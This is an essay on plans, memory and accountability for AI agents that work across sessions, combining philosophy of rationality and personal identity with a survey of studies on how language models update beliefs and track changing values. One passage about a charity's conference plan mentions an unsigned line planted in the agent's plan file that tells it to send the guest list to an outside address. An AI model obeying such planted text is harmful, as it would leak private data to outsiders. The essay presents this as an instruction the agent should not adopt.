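Plans usually start out incomplete. Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one diachronic norm of reasoning, which is to fill in partial plans. Suppose a woman decides in March to attend a meeting in Lisbon in June. At any given moment in March she can reasonably put off choosing a flight, but if she always puts it off, she will miss the meeting.

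In *Reasons without Persons*, Hedden defends time-slice rationality and denies that any basic norms of rationality relate attitudes at different times. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, notes that philosophers who explain rationality by requirements typically share some of this preference, favouring requirements on attitudes at a single time.

Hedden discusses a student who keeps changing her mind about her main subject and so never finishes her degree. He tries to find a fault in her state at a single time, arguing that her unsettled wishes don't fit her aim of getting a degree. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that on any given Tuesday she may be clear that she wants to study philosophy, which fits that aim. If so, Hedden can't call her irrational at any moment. The reviewer thinks Hedden might do better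 to accept this and say that she lacks decisiveness.

Snedegar also explores how a theory without diachronic norms might deal with partial plans. For example, it could require that at each moment the traveller either choose a flight or reasonably expect to choose one in time. On the last day when flights are available, she can no longer expect to choose one later, so if she does nothing she is at fault that day. This works as long as she still has the plan. If she lost all trace of it in April, nothing in her state of mind on the last day requires her to choose a flight.

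An agent that works in sessions is often in that position. On Hedden's view, the March session can still be at fault if it knew it was about to lose its context and left no note, because it failed to take a necessary means to its own end. But suppose it left a good note and a software error erased it. No session did anything wrong, yet the system accepted a task and never completed it. To call that a failure of the agent, we need a norm that applies to the whole system over time, as Snedegar's does. A reader who sides with Hedden could instead call the erasure a breakdown in the machinery, like a lost letter.

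### Resuming from a written plan

An agent is organising a conference for a charity. On Monday it compares several venues and writes a plan. In the plan, the venue for 12 June is the town hall, because it is the cheapest one with a lift. The remaining steps are to pay a deposit, find a caterer by Friday, and then send the invitations. The session ends and its context is lost. On Wednesday a new session starts with the written plan and no other information about Monday.

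If the new session adopts the plan, the note serves most of the functions Bratman attributes to an intention. The agent treats the venue as settled, looks for a caterer, and rules out any that won't deliver to the town hall.

It is less clear whether the note is the agent's intention or only evidence of one. A rival charity could read the same file and learn what the agent intended without intending anything itself. Bratman says an earlier intention has to persist and become an updated intention at the time of acting. It doesn't "reach its ghostly hand over time" and control the later action. So Wednesday's session must at least take up the plan as its own before it acts.

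But Clark and Chalmers's argument seems to apply to intentions as well as beliefs. If the software always loads the plan, and the agent normally carries it out without reopening the question, then the plan guides the system as a stored intention guides a person. The system need not lose its plans when no session is running, just as Inga doesn't lose hers when she falls asleep. So the note seems best described as part of the whole system's intention, as long as the system is set up to act on it. A plan in a file that no session opens fails this condition and is not an intention at all. If we consider Wednesday's conversation alone, the note is evidence until the agent adopts it.

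We can test how a system treats its plan by seeing whether it compares the venues again each time it starts. If two venues are equally good and each session picks one at random, five sessions will all pick the same one only

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

of the time. Each choice would be reasonable in itself, but the charity would probably have to send out corrected invitations. If the agent treats Monday's decision as settled, it avoids this without having to believe that the town hall is better than the alternative.

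The agent should reconsider when it learns something it didn't allow for in Monday's decision. Suppose it learns from an email on Wednesday that the town hall's lift will be out of order until July. The plan lists the lift as a reason for choosing the town hall, so the agent should look for another venue. It can keep the date and the rest of the plan, like the law student who keeps her degree. If the plan had named only the town hall, the agent might not have seen why the email mattered. A useful plan therefore records when and why the agent made each decision, as well as what to do next.

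The lack of a recorded reason is weak evidence that there wasn't one. If the agent notices a cheaper hotel that the note doesn't mention, Monday's session may have overlooked it or rejected it after learning it was fully booked. Checking with a short phone call would be better than either ignoring the hotel or changing the venue at once.

Notes can also be wrong about what the agent has already done. If Monday's session stopped after the agent paid the deposit but before it recorded the payment, the plan will still list the deposit as unpaid. The agent should check with the town hall before it pays, because paying twice would be worse than a short delay. If a step is harmless to repeat, such as downloading a price list, the agent can do it again without checking.

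New information can change how the agent pursues its goal, but changing the goal itself requires authority. Foster distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it has authority to do, and asks whether an observation may alter a goal or only beliefs about how to achieve it. If the charity cancels the conference, the agent should drop the plan. If an unsigned line in the file tells it to send the guest list to an outside address, the agent should not treat that line as part of its plan just because it appears in the file.

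Hanson's chess player, who left to take a phone call and never returned, was no longer bound to move her queen. A session opened to continue work on the conference is more like a player who has returned to the board. The charity is still relying on the task, and the agent is still responsible for completing it, so the plan binds the new session even though it remembers none of the reasoning behind the plan. A session that the charity opens to translate a letter is not bound by the plan unless the agent is responsible for both jobs.

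### Answering for what one no longer remembers

If Wednesday's session can inherit a plan, it might also be accountable for what Monday's session did. John Locke connected memory, identity and accountability in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places, and held that a person extends as far back as this consciousness reaches. Locke thought that if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought with it the consciousness of the prince's past life, the result would be the same person as the prince, and accountable only for what the prince had done.

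Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning one used to assign actions and their merit. He thought human courts could justly punish a man for what he did while drunk, even if the man said he remembered nothing, because courts can't tell real ignorance from pretended ignorance. But he thought that on the day of judgment nobody would have to answer for something he knew nothing about.

In 1736 Joseph Butler objected that Locke's account was circular. I can remember paying a bill only if I was the one who paid it, so my memory presupposes that I am the same person and can't be what makes me the same. In 1785 Thomas Reid added the case of an officer who was flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard. As a young man he captured an enemy flag, and he still remembered the flogging. As an old general he remembered capturing the flag but had completely forgotten the flogging. On Locke's account, the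 general is the same person as the young officer, who is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. This is a contradiction because identity is transitive.

Later followers of Locke answered Reid by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories. They answered Butler by defining memory without reference to identity, as an apparent memory caused in the right way by an earlier experience. Many added other links, such as lasting intentions, and Bratman says that plans create continuity of this broadly Lockean kind. Chalmers's threads are also chains, and Congdon quotes him as sympathising with the psychological view of identity for both people and machines. An agent whose June notes summarise May, and whose May notes summarised April, resembles Reid's general. In June it may have no information about April, but an unbroken chain still connects it to April.

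Chains don't settle every question of identity. If an engineer copies a saved session, both copies continue the same chain, yet they can't both be identical to the original without being identical to each other. We may be able to hold an agent accountable without resolving such questions, and Locke's demand for recollection seems too strict anyway. Suppose a driver speeds through a village, hits a parked car, and loses all memory of the journey through concussion. Once he sees the camera footage, he can accept that he did it, pay for the damage, and drive more slowly. Similarly, a company can answer for a contract that everyone involved in signing it has forgotten, because it has the document and can still pay what it owes.

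To answer for an act, an agent therefore seems to need a reliable record connecting it to the act, and the ability to respond by explaining, making amends and acting differently. Recollection can help with the explanation. The driver can't say why he was speeding, and an agent can't say why it paid the deposit twice if its log records only the payments. It may invent a plausible story afterwards, but that isn't a memory of its reasons. A log of its reasoning at the time would be better evidence, especially if the agent can't edit it. Some people would add that an agent must feel remorse to be truly accountable, which a log can't provide. Remorse may be necessary for deserving blame, but an agent can correct a mistake without it.

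The run that paid the deposit has ended, so it can't do any of this, but the whole system can if it keeps the record and can change its later behaviour. Its makers and the charity may also have to answer for what it did, especially if they gave it access to a bank account but no way to check past payments.

Foster takes a similar view of memory. Any running program has state, meaning stored information that affects what it does next. Foster reserves the word "memory" for state that we interpret as part of an agent's continuing identity, including its beliefs, experience, commitments and goals. By this definition, the conference plan is memory because the agent is still committed to it, whereas the cached results that help it run faster are only state. The distinction is useful, but it assumes that we can already say which agent is continuing. Foster asks whether an agent remains the same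 agent after its memory moves to new hardware, and which of two copies is the original, but leaves both questions open.

We can often handle commitments without deciding which system is the agent. If the charity's system starts two copies from Monday's plan, each has an equally good claim to the plan, and both may hire a caterer. Identifying the original wouldn't prevent that. The system needs a rule that assigns each task to one copy, and a shared record of which copy has each task.

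## How current AI systems do when tested

A shared record helps an agent only if the agent draws the right conclusions from it. Researchers have tested whether language models do this, for example by giving a model evidence and checking how far its predictions change, or by changing a fact many times and asking for its latest value. In most of these tests, all the information is in the model's context window, so a lost record can't explain the model's mistakes. The dates of the results matter because newer models no longer fail in some of these ways.

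### Responding to evidence

It is hard to check directly whether a model follows Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, because we often don't know what it believed beforehand. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayesian learning that avoids this problem. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin and predicts the 51st. It then invents tosses 51 to 74 itself and predicts the 75th. The invented tosses contain no information about the coin. One invented run may push the prediction up and another may push it down, but over many runs the average prediction should stay where it was:

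P(heads on toss 51 | first 50) = average of P(heads on toss 75 | first 50 and the invented tosses)

A model has the martingale property if its predictions stay the same on average as it adds outcomes it generated itself to its data. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and four OpenAI models up to GPT-4 for this property, using coins that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time. Most models passed when they generated 25 tosses, but GPT-4 failed with two of the three coins. More models failed when they generated 100 tosses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test about patients' symptoms and diseases.

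Failing the longer test shows that these models' predictions were not consistently Bayesian, but it doesn't show that the models misjudged the 50 real tosses. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each invented toss has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of going wrong somewhere in 100 tosses.

Later tests had mixed results. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, published in March 2025, also used coin tosses, because a researcher can calculate the correct prediction for them. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) summarises that paper as showing that models can update correctly after many tosses, even if they start with a biased expectation.

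He and colleagues ran their own tests on less tidy questions, such as forecasts of world events, opinions that people had posted online for others to challenge, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model read each answer and judged how confident the tested model was at the start of its reasoning and at the end. They then fitted the line

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

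For a Bayesian, M should be zero, because someone who can predict that she will be more confident after thinking should be more confident already. If a model's beliefs of 0.3 usually fall to 0.2 and its beliefs of 0.7 usually rise to 0.8, M is 0.5, and the model is becoming entrenched in its first opinion. Many models, including GPT-4o, showed this entrenchment in tests by He and colleagues. Stronger entrenchment was associated with less accurate forecasts.

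Using a judge is a weakness of this design. People often begin tentatively and end firmly, and models may write the same way. If the judge mistakes a tentative opening for low confidence, M will be positive even when the model's opinion hasn't changed. He and colleagues got consistent results with several judges, but all the judges might make this mistake.

Another measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, compares how much a model changes its beliefs with how much Bayes' rule says it should. For two rival claims A and B and some evidence *e*, the rule requires

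change in ln [P(A) / P(B)] = ln [P(e | A) / P(e | B)]

The coefficient is the correlation, across many cases, between how much a model's beliefs changed and how much Bayes' theorem required them to change. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models scored higher. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models in strategic interactions where they lacked some of the relevant information. The models could update in an approximately Bayesian way, but got worse at it as the interaction went on. A model that always changed its beliefs by half the required amount would still have a correlation of 1, so underreacting to evidence by a constant factor can't explain this decline.

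The most favourable results are also the most recent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) reports tests in a made-up scientific world, where a model runs experiments to work out which class a protein belongs to. Another model invents new names for the classes and experiments each time, so the tested model can't rely on facts from its training. The researchers compare the tested model's beliefs with those a perfect Bayesian would hold after the same experiments, which isolates errors in updating. They also calculate how well a perfect Bayesian would do if it chose its own experiments, which shows how much worse the model's discoveries are because of those errors.

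They measure errors in updating by

KL = Σ P(θ) ln [P(θ) / Q(θ)]

where P(θ) is the correct probability for class θ and Q(θ) is the model's. Suppose two classes are equally likely. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an error of about 0.5. If it rules one out completely, the error is about 6.2, because the calculation replaces a probability of zero with one in a million. The measure is severe on models that discard a live possibility, and rightly so, since new evidence can't easily bring it back.

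Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler worlds and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer even in worlds where no exact formula was available.

So the failures in the 2024 tests don't show a permanent limit on language models. But a problem with fixed starting probabilities is easy to recognise as a calculation, unlike an election forecast, so a model might apply Bayes' rule perfectly to proteins and still become entrenched in its opinion of a candidate.

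### Coherence and wording

An agent's beliefs at a single time can also conflict with one another. Filbry and colleagues test for this with sets of bets that are certain to lose. If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5 when exactly one of them must happen, it should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets, one on each event, that together will return exactly $1. Their questions are about future events, such as whether a film will get a rating of 95 per cent or higher. A coherent model must give an event the same probability however the question describes it, and must give a rating of 90 or higher at least as high a probability as one of 95 or higher.

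Researchers ask related questions both in a single chat and in separate chats. In a single chat, the model can look back at its earlier answers and make the next one fit, but across separate chats any coherence has to come from its weights. If any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, as Hedden's Uniqueness principle says, then two chats with the same information should agree. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong, even if neither contradicted itself.

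A model's preferences can also be incoherent. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function fits its choices, because a utility function gives each option a number and A's number would have to be higher than itself. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicited models' preferences, calculated utilities from them, and concluded that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases from their training. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* cites a 2025 finding that larger models have fewer circular preferences. Such findings need to be compared with chance, because random choices between each pair of three options would avoid a circle three-quarters of the time.

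A model's choices can be perfectly coherent only because of how the experimenter asks the questions. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the experimenter lists each pair in alphabetical order. Its choices fit a utility function perfectly, but that function ranks outcomes alphabetically. Asking each question again with the options reversed would expose this, because the model would contradict all its earlier choices. This worry is realistic, since He and colleagues cite evidence that models acting as judges favour answers in certain positions.

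A utility function with some random error may still describe a model well if rewording a question changes the model's choice only when two options are nearly equal. But if rewording reverses choices between very different outcomes, the utilities reflect the wording of the questions as much as the model's preferences. The claim in *Utility Engineering* therefore depends on how thoroughly it was tested with different wordings. If it holds up under those tests, it supports the idea that weights can keep a model's concerns stable across conversations without any memory of earlier choices.

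### Finding the latest value

An agent that keeps a full record often has to pick out the current version of a fact from among many old ones. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this with up to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools". The test updated each category's value 3 to 400 times, mixing updates to different categories together, then asked the model for the latest value of each. Wang and Sun finished testing in May 2025.

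The models' accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. At 400 updates per category, the largest models were still fairly accurate, but all but one of the next-largest had fallen to zero. Wang and Sun also kept the text the same length and changed only how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories but right less than 5 per cent of the time when asked about 46, which suggests that the length of the text was not the main problem.

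Wang and Sun also told the models to forget earlier values. At 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and many of the wrong answers were now values that came just before the instruction. They got much better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for all the current values and the model answered, as if that task were finished. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

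In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (March 2026), Chattaraj and Raj reported a similar test of 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, but asked for the first value as well as the latest. On average, the models found the latest value 94 per cent of the time with three values per category, but only 3 per cent of the time with 300. They recalled the first value almost perfectly with up to 50 values, but only about 25 per cent of the time with 300.

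The averages hide large differences. Chattaraj and Raj give each model an overall score for finding the latest value, with a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170, GPT-5 about 98, and OpenAI's older o1 only 22. Yet o1 recalled the first value perfectly even when there were 300 values. Under their scoring formula, a score of 22 means that o1 got at least half the answers wrong, on average, when there were only 3 or 10 values. A model with such good recall could probably retrieve the last of ten values, so o1 may have misunderstood the request, or its answers may have been misread in scoring.

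Chattaraj and Raj say that new information usually disrupts people's memory of old information more than the reverse, and that their models show the opposite pattern. Wang and Sun say that people's recall stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference, while the models' accuracy keeps falling. Both comparisons rely on earlier psychology experiments in which people recalled items from memory, whereas the models had the whole list available. A person with a printed copy could start at the bottom and look for the last entry. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions and tools. Until someone does this with the 46 categories, we can't tell from these results how people would compare.

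### Why old values win

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, looked inside models to find out why they make these mistakes. They first confirmed that old values were the cause. Of 333 wrong answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of the variable in the question. When there were 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them in 32 of 36 cases, even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right. GPT-5 did much worse in Chattaraj and Raj's test, perhaps because it had to report on 46 categories at once instead of a single variable.

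The researchers then trained a simple program, called a probe, to identify the current value from a model's internal state just before it answered. When Qwen gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 85 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a small Llama model. When they shuffled the labels as a check, the probability fell to between 3 and 6 per cent. These models still held the current value but failed to use it.

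The fault seems to lie in how the model distributes its attention over the earlier text. When Qwen answered wrongly, old values had a share of its attention about 19 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly. Guo and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified model that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. Suppose the current value gets three times as much attention as any single old value. If there are *k* old values, the model gives the right answer with probability

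3 / (3 + k)

The current value's share is 60 per cent with two old values and under 5 per cent with 64, although it is still the largest single share. Redirecting attention towards the current value, without further training, corrected most of these mistakes in several families of open models and left nearly all the correct answers unchanged.

Reminding a model that a value is out of date can make it more likely to give that value. In one experiment, a user's messages included a statement that an earlier preference no longer applied. Moving this statement closer to the question raised the share of Qwen's answers that gave an old value from 15 to 37 per cent. GPT-4o gave no old values with the statement in either position. The result resembles Wang and Sun's finding about the instruction to forget. It suggests that for agents that keep notes, at least if they run on weaker models, it is safer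 to replace "venue: town hall" with the new venue than to add a line at the end of the file saying that the town hall is no longer the venue.

These results give some practical support to defenders of forgetting, since a model that can't disregard old values may do better without them. But redirecting the model's attention also worked, and it left the old values available for questions about the past.

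### Whether models forget gradually

Other researchers think language models lose evidence gradually, as people do. In January 2026, Tran, Steenhuis and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting as a Feature*, proposed that a model updates its beliefs by the rule

new belief ∝ P(new evidence | θ) × (old belief)^γ

where θ is a possible state of the world and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, this is Bayes' rule. If γ is 0.9, each piece of evidence loses a tenth of its weight at every step, so all the evidence together never counts for more than 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 fresh observations, however long the model has been watching.

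Whether such a model is irrational depends on its environment. Discounting old reports is sensible when the model is tracking something that changes, like the depot's entrances, but it throws away good evidence when the model is estimating the fixed bias of a coin. A measured value of γ would therefore mean little until we had decided how stable the environment was supposed to be.

Tran and colleagues claim that language models forget at rates similar to people's, but their paper gives no evidence for this. It reports no value of the forgetting parameter γ for any model and no results from people. Their experiments instead test a method in which a drop in a model's confidence prompts it to check its reasoning. The method raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 80.4 to 84.6 per cent.

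The tests with repeated updates are also evidence against gradual decay as a complete explanation. If evidence only faded with age, the latest value would be the easiest to retrieve, but many models miss it. The models did recall the first value less accurately as more values followed it, so they may also lose some access to old information.

### Holding something without writing it down

Wang and Sun describe their results as showing a limit on working memory, but every value in their test was in the text. Human working memory can also hold something nobody has written down, such as a number someone has just thought of. In Beckmann and Butlin's example of a rhyming poem, Claude seems to have picked its rhyme in advance, which suggests that language models can do this briefly.

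In a stricter test, an experimenter would ask a model to think of a number from one to ten without revealing it, then make ten copies of the conversation and ask each copy about a different number. If the model had settled on a number, exactly one copy should answer yes. If it had not, each copy would make up an answer when asked, and none or several might answer yes.

Failing this test would show that the model's claim to be holding a number was false, but the model could still play the game by writing the number in a private note and consulting the note before each answer. By the standard of bounded optimality, a program that wrote the note would be better than one that relied on an ability it lacked.

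### Long histories and short notes

Newer models can easily track a single changing variable, but they still struggle when many changes depend on one another. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues gave two models logs of 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between 16 slots in a warehouse. With the whole log and explicit rules available, the models had to say what was in a particular slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Opus reached its output limit on nine others. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which these figures don't cover.

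When Guo and colleagues replaced the log with a summary of the current contents of the slots, both models answered all 40 questions correctly. So they could read the final state when it was in front of them but couldn't reliably work it out from the history. A small error rate could explain this. An agent that handled each operation correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would get through 2,048 operations without a mistake only

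0.999²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 13%

of the time. At 99.99 per cent it would succeed about 81 per cent of the time. Some mistakes would not affect the slot in question, so its answers would be right somewhat more often than this.

The comparison shows that a short summary can be much more useful than a complete record. But the researchers wrote the summaries and made sure they were accurate. An agent writing its own summary would need to keep track of the same 2,048 operations. It could update the summary after each operation, or write a program to replay the log, which is how the researchers checked the answers.

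In another version of the warehouse log, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them. Opus got 12 of 17 questions right on this version, compared with 16 of 17 when each line stated its effect immediately. Real plans often involve waiting for confirmation, so this is worth testing further, but 17 questions are too few to tell how much difficulty the delay adds.

Models did much better on shorter decisions. In 24 scenarios about buying supplies or scheduling work, the user revised the constraints, and only one action was best at the end. Each of four reasoning models chose that action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining cases were invalid or unfinished outputs and technical failures, and none clearly showed a model following an outdated constraint. Current models therefore seem able to keep to a revised plan when the history is manageable.

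Designers can also try to prevent errors by having a memory system delete old material before the model sees it. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed at China Mobile. It removes outdated preferences, empty greetings and dangerous content from an agent's store, and lets unused entries fade at a rate the designers set. In tests on records from the company's own customer assistant, Gu and colleagues report that retrieval was 1.31 times as fast, and that the system removed all the hazardous content and kept more than 70 per cent of the high-value content. They present this retention rate as a success, but the system could have lost nearly 30 per cent of the material an agent most needs. Faster retrieval doesn't show that the assistant's answers improved, and researchers outside the company would need to repeat the tests.

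There is less evidence about whether agents keep to rules over weeks of work, as software repeatedly replaces their history with summaries. Huang and colleagues observe that most recent tests of agents use short tasks without long-term interaction. How well a model finds a value in a list is a poor guide to whether it will still follow a rule that the user stated once, at the beginning, after forty summaries.

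### Where the fault lies

Suppose a charity tells its agent never to email guests without approval, and a month later the agent emails them all a reminder without asking. The software may have dropped the rule from a summary. The model may have ignored the rule even though it was in the context window. Or the charity's wording may not have made clear whether a reminder counted as an email to guests. An investigator can tell these causes apart by rerunning the last step with the original rule added, and then with a clearer version. If adding the original rule prevents the email, the memory system was at fault. If only the clearer version works, the problem was the wording, though a better model might have asked what the charity meant.

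Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, especially a complex one. If the agent breaks the rule in one run out of five, a single good run after the investigator adds the rule proves very little. Unlike the investigator, the charity needs to know how often the whole system breaks the rule, whichever part causes the failure.

Whether a failure counts as irrational also depends on the definition of rationality. A model that returns an old value when the current one is in its context window falls short under Russell and Norvig's standard and the time-slice view, because the evidence is available to it now. It also falls short under bounded optimality if another program on the same hardware could have kept a running list of current values.

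If the software has deleted the current value and the model gives the best answer the remaining text supports, the model still falls short of Russell and Norvig's standard but has made no mistake on the time-slice view. A test that reports only the number of wrong answers does not distinguish this failure from one where the value is still in the text and the model gets it wrong.
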